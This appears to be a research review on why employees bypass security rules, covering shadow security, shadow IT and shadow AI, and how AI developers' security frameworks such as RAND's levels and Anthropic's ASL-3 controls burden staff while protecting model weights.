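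The same conditions may explain why Moody and colleagues found no effect of punishment. They surveyed Finnish graduates about careless use of USB sticks, poor password practice and leaving computers unlocked, none of which is malicious. Finland, like the United States, also ranks low on acceptance of unequal power. But it ranks high on discomfort with uncertainty, which should have made sanctions work better, so the explanation is only partial. Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) have urged researchers to examine the assumptions of deterrence theory directly before applying it to security. Researchers could start with the assumption that employees know what the penalty is.

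Sanctions may also work indirectly. *Understanding the Effects of Formal and Informal Controls on Employee Information Security*, a meta-analysis by Liu, Zhang and colleagues awaiting publication in 2026, found that formal controls improve compliance partly by changing how employees perceive informal ones. A written rule can teach people what their colleagues think is acceptable, and they may come to agree. If so, comparing the effects of formal rules and norms underestimates the rules, because some of their effect is attributed to norms. A rule that people openly break without punishment would presumably teach employees that breaking it is acceptable.

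### One model from eleven theories

Moody and colleagues tested 11 theories on the same 274 people and measured how much of the variation in intentions each one explained. Neutralization explained 35%, deterrence 38%, planned behaviour 55% and an extended version of protection motivation theory 60%. The comparison favours theories with more factors, because extra factors nearly always improve the fit. Neutralization had one factor and the extended protection motivation theory had six.

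Moody and colleagues then merged the overlapping factors into a single model and tested it on 393 new respondents. The model explained 68% of the variation in intentions. Fear and habit had significant effects, but punishment, rewards and costs, and whether people could comply without help did not. The strongest factor by far was role values, meaning whether an act seems appropriate, justified and acceptable given the person's work.

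This result would be important for an AI developer if it held up, because it suggests that a researcher who sees moving checkpoints around as a normal part of research will do it whatever the penalty. But the survey's questions make the link between approving of an act and intending to do it look stronger than it is. Respondents rated whether an employee's action in a scenario was smart, was acceptable and fitted the nature of the job, then estimated whether they would do the same. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.83. Someone who has just called an act smart and acceptable is unlikely to say they would never do it, so the survey may have measured one opinion twice. Moody and colleagues ran a statistical check for this and ruled it out, but no such check can show that approval came before intention.

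The role of neutralization also varied between the surveys. In the first, each of the six justifications had a correlation of only about 0.1 with intention. In the second, a shortened neutralization scale had a correlation of 0.68 with intention. In the final model, neutralization predicted reactance, which Moody and colleagues measured as denial that any security problem exists. People who excused the lapse more readily were also more likely to think the warnings were exaggerated.

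### Two weeks of remote work

For *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress*, Posey and Shoss (2022) asked more than 330 remote employees in a wide range of industries to report their stress and their compliance with security policies over ten workdays. They also interviewed 36 other professionals whom the pandemic had forced to work from home. In the survey, 67% of participants reported failing to follow the policies fully at least once, with an average of one failure in every 20 job tasks.

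The lapses were probably not spread evenly among participants. If everyone did five tasks a day with the same one-in-20 chance of a lapse on each, only about 8% would have gone ten days without one, but a third did. Either some people or some jobs account for many of the violations, or some participants did not report theirs.

When participants knowingly broke a rule, they gave one of three reasons in 85% of cases: to do their own job better, to get something they needed, or to help others get their work done. They reported wanting to cause harm in 3%. Posey and Shoss conclude that violations without malice were 28 times as common as retaliatory ones. They also report that around 18% of violations were meant to help a coworker, as in the cases of Jim and the researcher's teammate.

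The 85% is a little high as a count of workarounds, because "to get something I needed" could describe a film for the evening as well as a file for a report, and only the file fits the narrow definition. The 3% is probably too low, since a saboteur has little reason to join a university survey or to confess in one. Even if such incidents are rare, they might deserve most of a security team's attention where one theft of weights could do more damage than thousands of shared passwords.

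The study's most useful finding is that people were substantially more likely to break rules knowingly on days when they reported more stress. This is harder to attribute to character than a finding from a one-off survey, because the daily reports showed the same employees complying on some days and not on others. The sources of stress included family demands, fears about job security and the security policies themselves. Participants broke more rules when they worried that following them would slow their work, take extra effort, change how they did their jobs or make them feel constantly watched. This fits the idea of a compliance budget, though it does not show that the burden of one rule affects compliance with another. The link between stress and rule-breaking might also arise because people judge their own conduct more harshly on bad days, or because breaking a rule can itself be stressful.

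### Intentions, claims and behaviour

Most of this research measures what employees say about their compliance, not their behaviour. In 21 of the 25 studies that Cram and colleagues combined, employees reported whether they intended to comply. In five, they reported what Cram and colleagues call actual compliance, by rating their agreement with a statement such as "I comply with the policy". One study measured both.

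Cram and colleagues had enough data to compare intended and actual compliance for only two factors, and they found a significant difference for one of them, rewards. Trang and Brendel found no meaningful difference between studies that used scenarios and studies that asked about people's real workplaces. But both kinds of study rely on self-reports, so their agreement shows only that people answer consistently. One of the real-workplace questions that Trang and Brendel quote also asks people to predict their behavior, specifically whether they would avoid misusing the internet "in the future".

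Scenarios do have advantages. Moody and colleagues argue that people find it less intimidating to say what they would do in a scenario than to admit what they did last week, and that a scenario, unlike a general question, specifies which rule is at stake. In an example they take from Siponen and Vance, most people would deny that they break the law, but might answer differently if asked whether they ever drive over the speed limit. Similarly, a researcher could sincerely say that she follows the company's security policy while keeping a borrowed model checkpoint in her folder.

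An employee might also not know what the policy says. Cram and D'Arcy, in *Barking Up the Wrong Tree*, question the use of policy compliance as a measure at all, partly because employees vary in how well they know their company's policies and the policies vary in clarity and completeness. They add that the link between compliance and outcomes for the organisation is ambiguous. For example, an employee who follows a poor policy perfectly can still leave the company exposed.

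Another weakness is that respondents usually report both their compliance and its supposed causes in the same survey. Someone who wants to appear responsible will report a good attitude, strict colleagues and perfect compliance, and the three will correlate even if none causes another. This would inflate compliance's correlation with attitudes and norms more than its correlation with severity of punishment, since saying that a penalty is mild does not make anyone look bad. It could explain part of the ranking in the table above.

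Observation reveals causes that compliance surveys capture only indirectly. In the hospital barcode study, the researchers traced many of the nurses' workarounds to equipment that failed or did not fit the room. In a survey, these problems would appear only as a belief that complying is burdensome or as low confidence in one's ability to comply. A nurse who cares about safety still cannot scan a wristband that a patient has chewed. However, observers cannot see whether a nurse thought the rule was pointless. The hospitals' override rate also cannot serve as a check on Posey and Shoss's figure of one task in 20, because the remote workers in their study counted only lapses they knew about and chose to report.

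A better test would measure employees' beliefs first and then record what each of them did with a particular control over the following months, though it would still miss workarounds that leave ordinary log entries. Until researchers run such tests, the most trustworthy findings are those that different methods support. One such finding concerns the time and effort that complying takes, which appears as a factor in the surveys, the interviews behind the compliance budget and the studies of bedside care. The large figures for attitude and norms come almost entirely from people's descriptions of themselves.

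### Blaming the individual

People outside the field explain non-compliance differently. Ophoff and Renaud took 26 causes of non-compliance from the research literature and turned each into a plain statement, such as "People are overloaded with work". They paid 40 people recruited online to sort the statements from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement. Grouping participants who sorted the statements in similar ways produced six shared points of view.

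Those views mostly put the blame on individuals. The largest group, of nine people, gave dishonesty and habit as the strongest explanations. It firmly rejected the idea that people find convenient alternatives to security requirements, though staff in the hospital studies did so every day. A second group, of six, strongly disagreed that security gets in the way of people's jobs. Only a group of three thought that people comply up to a point and then look for workarounds. One of them described emailing work to a personal address to finish it on a home computer.

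Ophoff and Renaud call this difference between public and academic opinion an "attribution gulf", and argue that people who blame individuals will design remedies aimed at individuals. Posey and Shoss similarly complain that many managers assume a violation must be either ignorant or malicious. Ophoff and Renaud's study of forty online participants shows that such opinions exist but not how common they are. The researchers did not ask whether participants ran security for a company, so the study gives no evidence about what security teams at AI developers believe.

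The gap may also be narrower than it looks. Ophoff and Renaud classed only five of the 26 published causes as individual, but they put lack of knowledge, frustration, overconfidence and lack of interest under a separate heading, cyber capital. Counting those four as individual would bring the total to nine. Much of the survey research also looks for causes inside the employee, because employees fill in the questionnaires. If the researcher with the borrowed checkpoint took part in a survey, her answers would record how burdensome she found the approval rule, but not that the only person who could approve her request was on a plane until noon.

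## How workarounds spread: shadow security, shadow IT and shadow AI

The researcher's old teammate copied the checkpoint for her and would presumably do the same for the next person who asked. Suppose a new colleague joins her team a month later and has to wait for access to the same files. She tells him whom to message. Unlike her, he never weighs the approval rule against a deadline, because he learns the shortcut in his first week as the way the team does things.

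It is hard to establish that workarounds spread this way. Most of the evidence comes from interviews in which employees describe habits their team already has, and a shared habit does not prove that anyone copied it. People who face the same slow form may each think of the same way around it. A faster form should end a workaround that people devised independently, but one that newcomers learn from colleagues may continue after the form is replaced, like the temporary fix in Alter's factory that the operators would not let the engineers remove.

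### Shadow security in a multinational company

The best-documented case is a large multinational company, where Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed 118 interviews with employees for *Learning from "Shadow Security"*. The employees worked in the United States or Britain, in departments such as customer service, finance and network maintenance. They volunteered through a company newsletter and received about $40 each. The head of information security promised that nobody would identify them or follow up what they said. The interviewers asked about the company's security rules but did not encourage anyone to confess to breaking them. Two of the three researchers had already used the same interviews for *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

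Kirlappos and colleagues found many employees who fell between the two groups used in earlier research, those who comply and those who do not. These employees cared about security but thought they could not follow the official rule and still get their work done, so they devised their own precautions, which the researchers called shadow security. One participant moved files on an unencrypted memory stick because it was quicker than following the policy, then deleted them from the stick. This precaution was sincere but weak, because someone who finds the stick can often recover deleted files.

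All 118 participants understood that the information they handled was sensitive, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Many of them also described trouble with the rules:

| What participants described | Number of 118 |
|---|---|
| Security measures blocked their main task | 53 |
| Following the rules slowed their work | 47 |
| They used an unofficial method to get past a block | 43 |
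| They made their own arrangements because IT support was slow | 38 |
| They wrote down passwords | 37 |
| They used a colleague's account | 13 |

Some accounts are direct evidence that employees copied workarounds from colleagues and helped each other with them. The first trick one employee learned from others on the job was how to get blocked attachments past the email filter. Another described a newcomer who used his teammates' logins for about four months while he waited for his own access, which came shortly before he was due to leave. Twenty participants, including one whose teammate turned people's screens upside down if they left them unlocked, said colleagues could also make each other more careful.

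Managers also passed on security rules, often in their own versions. Fifty-seven participants said they worked out what the company wanted by talking to their manager or colleagues, and 29 said their manager decided who could access the team's data. The three managers in the sample had received no security training. One employee described the resulting practice as "not policy, my own best practice".

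Security staff saw little of this because the workarounds kept work moving, so nothing failed in a way that would attract their attention. The company did not check how a control affected people's work once it was in place, and Kirlappos and colleagues warn that security staff may take a lack of complaints as proof that all is well. Line managers knew more, but they cared most about productivity. Eight employees who spoke up said that nobody seemed to act on their reports, including one who had objected when a contractor received a laptop that still held a director's files.

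The table shows how many participants raised each subject, which may be far fewer than the number it applied to. Thirteen participants, or 11%, mentioned using a colleague's account, whereas almost three quarters of the medical staff in the Israeli survey said they had done so when researchers asked them directly.

### A survey and a second company

Kirlappos (2016) extended the work in a doctoral thesis, also called *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, with a survey from the same company and interviews in another. The survey gave 1,488 employees scenarios with fixed answers. In one scenario, a work group urgently needed some files, but approval for access to the shared folder was slow. Of the 877 people who answered, 47% chose to email the files to the whole group, 30% to burn them to a disc, 15% to move them to an unrestricted folder and 8% to have someone share a login. Waiting for approval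 was not an option, so the survey measured which workaround people preferred but not how many would use one.

The second company, where 82 employees gave interviews, had already removed some of the friction. Forty-three of them said that it set up access quickly, which reduced the need to share passwords. It had also given staff a password manager, but 52 people mentioned that it did not work with every system, which led staff to keep writing passwords down. Sixty-four sent files by email or through outside storage services because setting up a team on the official system was awkward. Kirlappos concluded that a poorly planned fix can replace one kind of friction with another.

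Sixty-seven of the 82 interviewees (82%) said they devised their own security solutions. This is much higher than any figure in the first company's table, but the two sets of interviews use different categories, and the researchers may have known better what to look for in the second set.

The second company also provides some evidence that habits are local. Staff at two of its sites differed greatly in whether they cleared papers from their desks. Different norms could explain this, but so could differences in the offices themselves.

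According to Kirlappos, password sharing also depends on trust between colleagues, because each must believe the other will not report it. An employee who refuses to share a login protects the company but may damage a working relationship. The researcher's teammate faced this choice when the message about the checkpoint arrived.

### When managers tolerate workarounds

If the company does nothing about such violations, Kirlappos argues, they become a cultural norm. Often the person who could act is a manager who already knows about them. *Why Managers Tolerate Workarounds* (Röder et al., 2014) describes four workarounds that managers could have stopped but did not. The software company SAP funded the project, which drew on ten interviews in a hospital and twelve about retail supply chains. Doctors copied patient records to memory sticks or emailed them, to get a colleague's opinion or to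 work at home. Hospital staff kept using a standard password meant for emergencies. Retailers placed orders based on their own forecasts instead of the official ones, and fashion companies collected product data in spreadsheets instead of the standard system.

Röder et al. found that managers are more willing to tolerate a workaround when they expect it to save time or improve the work. One interviewee said that if he asked a hospital to block memory sticks, a senior doctor he had known for 20 years would object to having to write his papers at the hospital and never seeing his family. Managers are less willing when a violation could lead to legal trouble, lost revenue or scandal. For example, the hospital hid the names of famous patients from staff but left the memory stick ports open for other patients' records.

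The third influence is a weakness in the official system. If the software permits a shortcut, a manager who allowed it can later blame the software, which Röder et al. call a "scapegoat". The researcher's team lead could excuse the borrowed checkpoint on the grounds that the talk went well, a leak seems unlikely, and the storage system allowed the copy.

The study is small, and few of the people interviewed were in a position to make these decisions. The hospital sample had eight doctors, a security officer and an IT director, and the other sample had seven consultants and five retailers. Much of the evidence about managers' motives therefore comes from people around them. Some of the reasons may also be misclassified. Life-critical treatment is listed as a reason for managers to be strict, but the doctor quoted in support says that staff sometimes need quick access to everything, which sounds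 like a reason to be lenient.

A companion study, Röder, Wiesche and Schermann's *A Situational Perspective on Workarounds in IT-Enabled Business Processes* (2014), added interviews in accounting and the car industry, for a total of 38. At the hospital, doctors had to type a reason before opening a patient's record. On routine ward rounds they left the field blank, pasted in an old reason or wrote something like "important". When they opened the record of a patient they didn't usually treat, they gave a real reason. They had kept the safeguard for cases where they thought it mattered, but management could no longer use the field to trace most access.

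The companion study also found that people see a workaround as a process improvement if it saves time and nothing goes wrong, but as a failure of control if something does. Because nothing goes wrong on most days, managers find workarounds easy to tolerate.

### Shadow IT

Shadow IT is hardware, software or services that employees use for work without their organisation's approval. It overlaps with shadow security. At the second company, some employees backed up their work on personal drives, which they encrypted themselves, because official storage space was short.

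*Who is the IT Department Anyway* (van Acken, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) studied who uses shadow IT and why at the Dutch branch of a large professional services company. The researchers invited about 2,000 of its more than 5,000 employees to take an anonymous survey, analysed 450 responses, and interviewed 32 people. They distinguished four types of shadow IT: unapproved cloud services, self-installed applications, self-built tools (such as spreadsheets and small programs), and employees' own devices. Depending on the type of unapproved software and the setting, such as client projects, up to 63% of respondents reported using it. But 76% said they never used a private device or personal email account for work. All four types appeared across departments and ranks.

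The most common reason, given by ten of the 32 interviewees, was that the approved tools lacked a function they needed. Eight were used to a particular tool, five wanted to get round a block, and four had clients who required certain software. Staff could submit a tool to an online service desk for checks and approval, but they rarely did. One manager did not know who the IT department was, and described approaching it as "a negotiation you need to win". Whenever a prompt on his computer required a reason for installing something, he answered that he needed it for a client project. This may always have been true, but it was no more useful to the security team than the doctors' "important".

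Seventeen of the 32 did not know the company's policy on such tools, which means much of what they did was not a workaround in the narrow sense. Knowing the risks did not always stop people. Twenty-three mentioned data leaks as a danger, and some realised during the interview that their own team was probably breaking the rules.

One of the study's authors was an intern at the company, though the researchers say he worked independently. They did not manage to interview anyone from the IT department, so the study shows only how employees see the relationship.

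### The normalization of deviance

Five of the people van Acken and colleagues interviewed seemed to think a tool was safe because their team had used it for a long time. One said only that somebody had introduced it "a while ago" and that it had stayed. New employees learned to use such tools as established practice, and the researchers suggest these employees may not fully grasp the risks.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of a NASA space shuttle and its crew of seven in January 1986, after a seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights. The design allowed for none, but those shuttles had returned safely, so the engineers came to accept some damage, and later more. Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for this process, in which a group gradually accepts what it once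 saw as a warning because each time nothing bad happens.

In Vaughan's account, people at NASA were largely following the agency's own procedures, whereas the first person to use a workaround knows it departs from a rule. Her idea of the normalization of deviance fits workarounds best later, when newcomers have learned the practice and no longer see it as a departure.

A clean record is weak evidence of safety when harm is rare. If each use of a shortcut has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of *n* uses without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A team that uses a shortcut 300 times, or about six times a week for a year, has a 74% chance of seeing no harm if the risk is 1 in 1,000 per use, and a 99.7% chance if the risk is 1 in 100,000. A clean record is likely in both cases, so it is little help in telling them apart. By a common rule of thumb, *n* uses without harm rule out, with 95% confidence,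 only risks above about 3 ÷ *n* per use, which is 1% for 300 uses.

This assumes that the team would notice the harm. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so a team could have no recorded incidents even after its files had leaked.

### What the shortcuts gain and what they risk

These practices benefit the people who use them. Eight of the 32 interviewees at the Dutch company said that unapproved tools made them more efficient, and van Acken and colleagues cite earlier research that linked workarounds and shadow IT to better individual performance. The hospital got more work from doctors who took records home. Shadow security can also help the security team, because it reveals which controls do not work and that staff are willing to protect information if they can. But most of this evidence is employees' own impressions, which may be biased because people are unlikely to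 say that a tool they like slows them down.

The losses from a workaround often fall on someone other than the person who used it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) recounts that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. It also quotes research by IBM, which sells security products. Of the breached organisations IBM studied in 2025, one in five reported a breach involving unapproved AI, and organisations with a lot of unapproved AI paid on average $670,000 more per breach. Unapproved AI may not have caused the extra cost, since a company that cannot control its staff's AI tools may have weak security in general.

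Whether a shortcut is worthwhile depends on how much the company could lose. Suppose a shortcut saves a team 600 hours a year, worth $120,000 at $200 an hour. If the worst outcome is a loss of $670,000, the shortcut is worthwhile unless it raises the yearly chance of that loss by more than about 18 percentage points. If the worst outcome is the theft of a model worth $1 billion, an increase of about one in 8,300 is enough to cancel the savings. Research on ordinary offices can therefore support tolerating shortcuts that an AI developer should not tolerate, even if they save the same amount of time.

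### Unapproved AI at work

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval. Canale and Soulis describe generative AI as the fastest wave of shadow IT so far. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, reports that employees mostly use shadow AI to write and summarise documents, develop software, analyse data, prepare presentations and communicate with customers.

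The University of Melbourne ran the largest academic survey with KPMG (2025), an accounting firm that also advises companies on AI. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025), including more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). Of the workers, 58% regularly used AI at work. Among those who used it, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer.

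Companies with products to sell ran several of the newer polls. MarketingProfs covered one by Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* covered one by the computer maker Lenovo, and its *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* covered a third, which used the online polling service Pollfish.

| Survey | Date | Respondents | Main finding |
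|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | November 2024 to January 2025 | More than 32,000 workers, 47 countries | 44% had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies; 61% had avoided revealing their use |
| Cybernews | August 2025 | 1,003 employed adults, United States | 59% used AI tools their employer had not approved |
| Lenovo | December 2025 and January 2026 | 6,000 employees of large organisations, 12 countries | Up to a third used AI without oversight by the IT department |
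| Pollfish | May 2026 | 1,020 employees | 76% used AI tools they had found themselves |

The figures range from a third to three quarters largely because the survey questions differ. An employer may accept a tool that an employee found herself. Employees can use AI against policy only if their employer has one. In the Melbourne survey, only 40% of employees knew of a policy on generative AI (34% reported guidance and 6% a ban), and 19% did not know whether their employer had one. That is hard to reconcile with 44% breaking the rules, unless the 44% is a share of a smaller group or respondents were also thinking of other rules, such as limits on sharing data.

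Fortune (2025) covered an MIT study in which employees at over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, though only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. The 90% is a share of companies, so a company with a few regular users counts as much as one where everyone uses such tools.

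The Cybernews poll suggests that tolerant managers are common. In it, 57% said that their direct manager knew about their unapproved AI tools and supported their use. Among executives and senior managers, 93% used unapproved tools, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, although a poll of about 1,000 people cannot have included many executives. Managers who use such tools are badly placed to forbid them. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports that blind and low-vision software professionals described the same leniency. Some used AI in secret at companies that banned it, partly because the alternatives took them much longer than they took sighted colleagues. One senior participant had "turned a blind eye" to others' use when they seemed responsible and their work improved.

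A lack of good official tools probably explains part of these figures. In the Pollfish poll, 52% of workers said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. Staff at an AI developer rarely have that reason, because their employer makes some of the best AI tools.

AI agents, which can act on a user's computer as well as answer questions, may make unapproved tools multiply faster. An agent can write a script for one employee that her colleagues keep using, and some scripts run agents of their own. Canale and Soulis built a simple model in which unapproved tools grow exponentially once they produce new ones faster than the organisation retires old ones. For example, a company might start with ten tools that each lead to 0.2 new ones a month. If it retires a tenth of its tools every month, it will have about 31 after a year, and if it retires three tenths, about three. The same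 arithmetic would apply to a shortcut that people teach each other, until everyone who needs it has learned it. Canale and Soulis say that their model does not measure anything, and nobody appears to have measured how fast tools are created and retired inside a company.

### Why hidden behaviour is undercounted

People who break rules have reasons to keep quiet about it. One of the Dutch interviewees said partway through, "now I understand why this interview is anonymous". Alromaih, Flechais and Chalhoub interviewed 20 remote workers about their security habits for *Beyond the Office Walls* (2024). They rephrased the most sensitive questions so participants could answer from another person's point of view. This makes it easier to be frank, but some answers may be guesses about other people.

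*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared what online research workers admit with what they do. The study asked some of 2,500 people on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies, whether they had ever used AI to help complete one, and 11.3% said yes. The others took a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list are true of them but not which ones. Only some lists include the sensitive statement, so the difference in the average count estimates the share of people it applies to. This method gave 14.2%, which was not significantly higher.

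The researchers then compared the ChatGPT histories donated by 408 weekly users with the studies those people had completed, and found that 68.4% had used it on at least one study. Only about 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT every week. But even if nobody else had ever used AI on a study, the true figure for the survey group would be about 43%, at least three times what people reported. The gap may be smaller, because the 408 had completed about 1,750 studies each on average, which gave them many chances to use AI at least once.

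Embarrassment does not seem to explain most of the gap, because the list experiment kept individual answers private and barely changed the result. Some people may have forgotten using AI, or may not have counted one quick question to a chatbot as help. Interviews about workarounds probably miss habits for the same reason, since employees will not mention shortcuts they no longer notice. The figures cover any AI help, whether or not the study allowed it, so they do not measure rule-breaking.

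Asking whether people have ever done something, rather than how often they do it, makes an even larger difference. Of the 408 people, 68.4% had used AI at least once, but they did so in only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and 21 people accounted for 64% of those cases. Most of the shadow AI surveys ask a version of the first question, so their results could describe a workplace where most people occasionally use a forbidden tool or one where a small group depends on it. A security team would need to respond differently to each.

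Software that detects unapproved tools does not rely on employees' honesty, but it makes other errors. Canale and Soulis tested a detector for AI agents on one workstation with 12 artificial agents. It found all of them in most runs, but a scan caught an agent that ran only intermittently about one time in three. Simpler rules based only on a program's behavior also flagged ordinary software that behaved the same way. A review of 107 studies, which Canale and Soulis cite, concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate shadow IT. Scans also cannot show whether an employee found a tool herself or a colleague recommended it, so better detection would not show how much of the practice spreads by copying.

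## What AI developers' security frameworks ask of staff

AI developers write their security rules mainly to stop someone stealing a model's weights, whereas the hospitals and offices in these studies wrote theirs for everyday risks, such as a lost memory stick or a mixed-up dose. Most leading companies have published a safety or security framework, a document that links the dangers of a model to the protection it needs. These frameworks focus much more on attackers than on the employees who have to follow the controls.

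### RAND's five security levels

Several of these documents refer to a scale from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. Each level describes the strongest kind of attacker that a developer could probably withstand.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
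| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those states |

SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, so a company that could keep out organised criminals but not a dishonest engineer would not meet it. RAND described the scale's attacker categories as points on a continuum and had experts estimate which attackers could carry out each method of theft. Only two of the report's 32 interviewees were specialists in insider threats. Eight were senior security staff at AI companies, so the report probably reflects the views of people who design controls better than those of people who wait for approvals.

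Three of RAND's main recommendations directly concern insiders. The first is to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. A researcher would not be able to keep a checkpoint in her own project folder, however convenient that is. RAND wanted to eliminate stray copies like the one the researcher in the invented case got from her old teammate.

RAND also recommended giving fewer people access to the weights, so that fewer people could steal them or have their accounts taken over. But those who lose access will sometimes need the weights, and they may wait longer if the company also reduces the number of people who can approve requests. In the invented case, one approver being on a plane held up the work.

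The last of the three is to harden the interfaces that let staff query a model without exposing its files. This may even reduce friction, because staff who cannot copy the weights need a colleague's approval less often. But engineers who compress a model, or researchers who study its internal workings, may need fuller access. A company also cannot keep its weights offline, because, as RAND noted, customers expect to reach the model online at any time.

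### Why research secrets are harder to confine

RAND left research secrets out of its 2024 recommendations but addressed them in a later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A rival that stole a few good ideas could therefore save a lot of computing.

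Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but an insight may fit in one sentence and be known to many people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain an insight, including conversations and a glance at a screen. The experts they consulted rated spying through human contacts and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. A researcher can leak an insight by saying too much at a conference, without bypassing any technical control.

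The main measure is compartmentalization, which becomes stricter from the second to the fifth of the five insight security levels. It reduces the number of devices that hold an insight and the number of people who know all of it. The levels mirror those for model weights, and a company needs adequate protection for its weights before it adds the measures for insights. It can aim for different levels for each, such as the fourth for weights and the second for insights, if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

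Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the effect on staff more directly than most reports do. They judge that the first two levels would burden staff very little because they consist of basic good practice. The third adds formal classification of information, an insider-threat programme and separated networks, and they think an ordinary company could probably manage it. The fourth and fifth could involve shielded rooms, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. At these levels, they expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, because protecting insights would mean restricting people's daily work and not just access to one digital object.

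The frameworks treat the burden of security measures as an organisational trade-off, without estimating the hours lost, and leave companies to decide whether the protection is worth it. The "minimal" burden they assign to the lower levels is therefore a judgement about each set of measures on its own, and it does not account for a compliance budget.

### Anthropic's controls, one by one

Anthropic has published a fairly specific list of its security controls. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model the company placed under its ASL-3 standard. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and does not correspond to RAND's SL3. The company said it had added more than 100 security controls, and its February 2026 risk report highlighted the ten below. Anthropic mostly described how each one hinders an attacker, and the demands on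 staff follow from how the control works.

| Control | How it hinders a thief | What it asks of an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slows the removal of very large files | Nothing, unless her work sends large files out |
| Two-party authorization | One stolen account is not enough to reach the weights | To give a reason and get a colleague's approval |
| Software allowlist | Blocks programs the company has not approved | To ask before using a new tool |
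| Hardware security keys | Defeats fake login pages | To carry the key and use it to log in |
| Device authorization | Shuts out unapproved machines | To work on a company-managed device |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Keeps weights inside approved storage | Never to park a copy elsewhere, even briefly |
| Hourly re-authentication | Makes a stolen login expire quickly | To log in again each hour when using a privileged cloud account |
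| Network segmentation | Stops an intruder moving between systems | To work across separate environments |
| Central monitoring | Reveals unusual activity | To accept that the company records her actions |
| Network source rules | Makes stolen credentials useless from outside | To do sensitive work from an approved network |

Most of these controls take little effort once an employee has the right equipment. A security key takes seconds to use, and monitoring requires no action from staff, although some of the remote workers in Posey and Shoss's study broke more rules when they worried about feeling watched. The allowlist and hourly re-authentication interrupt people more often, and two-party authorization is the only control that makes someone wait for another person.

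Anthropic's two-party authorization also requires an employee to justify each request, and the permission expires automatically. She cannot get approval days ahead in case she needs it, and she may need to make a new request if a job overruns. This is a sensible defense against theft, since Anthropic wants nobody to have standing access that an intruder could take over. It also means that the more work involves the weights, the more requests approvers have to handle.

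Anthropic also tightened the rules for changing code connected to the weights or to security systems. Some changes need extra reviewers, particular teams own the most critical parts, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically. To protect productivity, the company uses its AI model, Claude, to help review routine changes, such as small updates to approved work. The company said these measures would not significantly reduce "engineering velocity", but gave no figures. Even so, this is one of the few times a developer has publicly considered how its controls affect the pace of work.

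The plans that Anthropic published in October 2024, which it described as non-binding, also addressed usability (Anthropic, 2026). The company intended to give researchers "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights", much like RAND's hardened interfaces. Other plans asked more of staff, with several levels of clearance, permissions tailored to each role, a strict process for installing any software, and a block on devices that fall behind on security updates. An insider-threat programme would teach employees about the risk and encourage them to report it.

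The controls had gaps when Anthropic put them into force, and the company evidently knew that its practice differed from them. In May 2025, it listed among its next steps "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and better tracking of how quickly it dealt with exceptions. It did not say how many exceptions and bypasses there were or who had approved them. Some may have been authorized exceptions, and others technical faults or tolerated workarounds.

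Since then Anthropic has asked staff to accept more compartmentalization and monitoring. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance could read its full risk reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, now guarantees the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, and the rest receive one with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because some material is highly sensitive and the company is growing. But the policy also relies on employees who have read the unredacted report to object if the public version is misleading, and restricting access reduces the number who could do so.

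The same policy includes a goal called "eyes on everything", under which Anthropic plans to log all critical AI-development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, including suspicious behaviour by its own staff. This would require no extra steps from employees, but it would make those who take shortcuts more likely to be caught. In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the platforms its computing runs on (Anthropic, 2026).

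### Why a limit on outgoing data costs most staff nothing

Anthropic called its limit on outgoing data experimental, whereas many of the other controls follow established practice elsewhere. The limit works because weights are so much bigger than almost anything else that leaves the company. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes, and the company allows data to leave the protected systems at no more than 1 megabyte per second. The numbers are illustrative, since Anthropic has not published its limit. Copying out the whole model would take

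2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days.

Under a limit of one megabyte per second, an employee who sends out a 5-megabyte presentation would wait five seconds. A 750-word answer from a model is roughly 5 kilobytes, so the same connection could carry about 200 of them each second. Employees don't have to fill in a form or ask a colleague, and they may never find out that the limit exists. A thief would have to send data constantly for more than three weeks while the security team watched for that kind of traffic.

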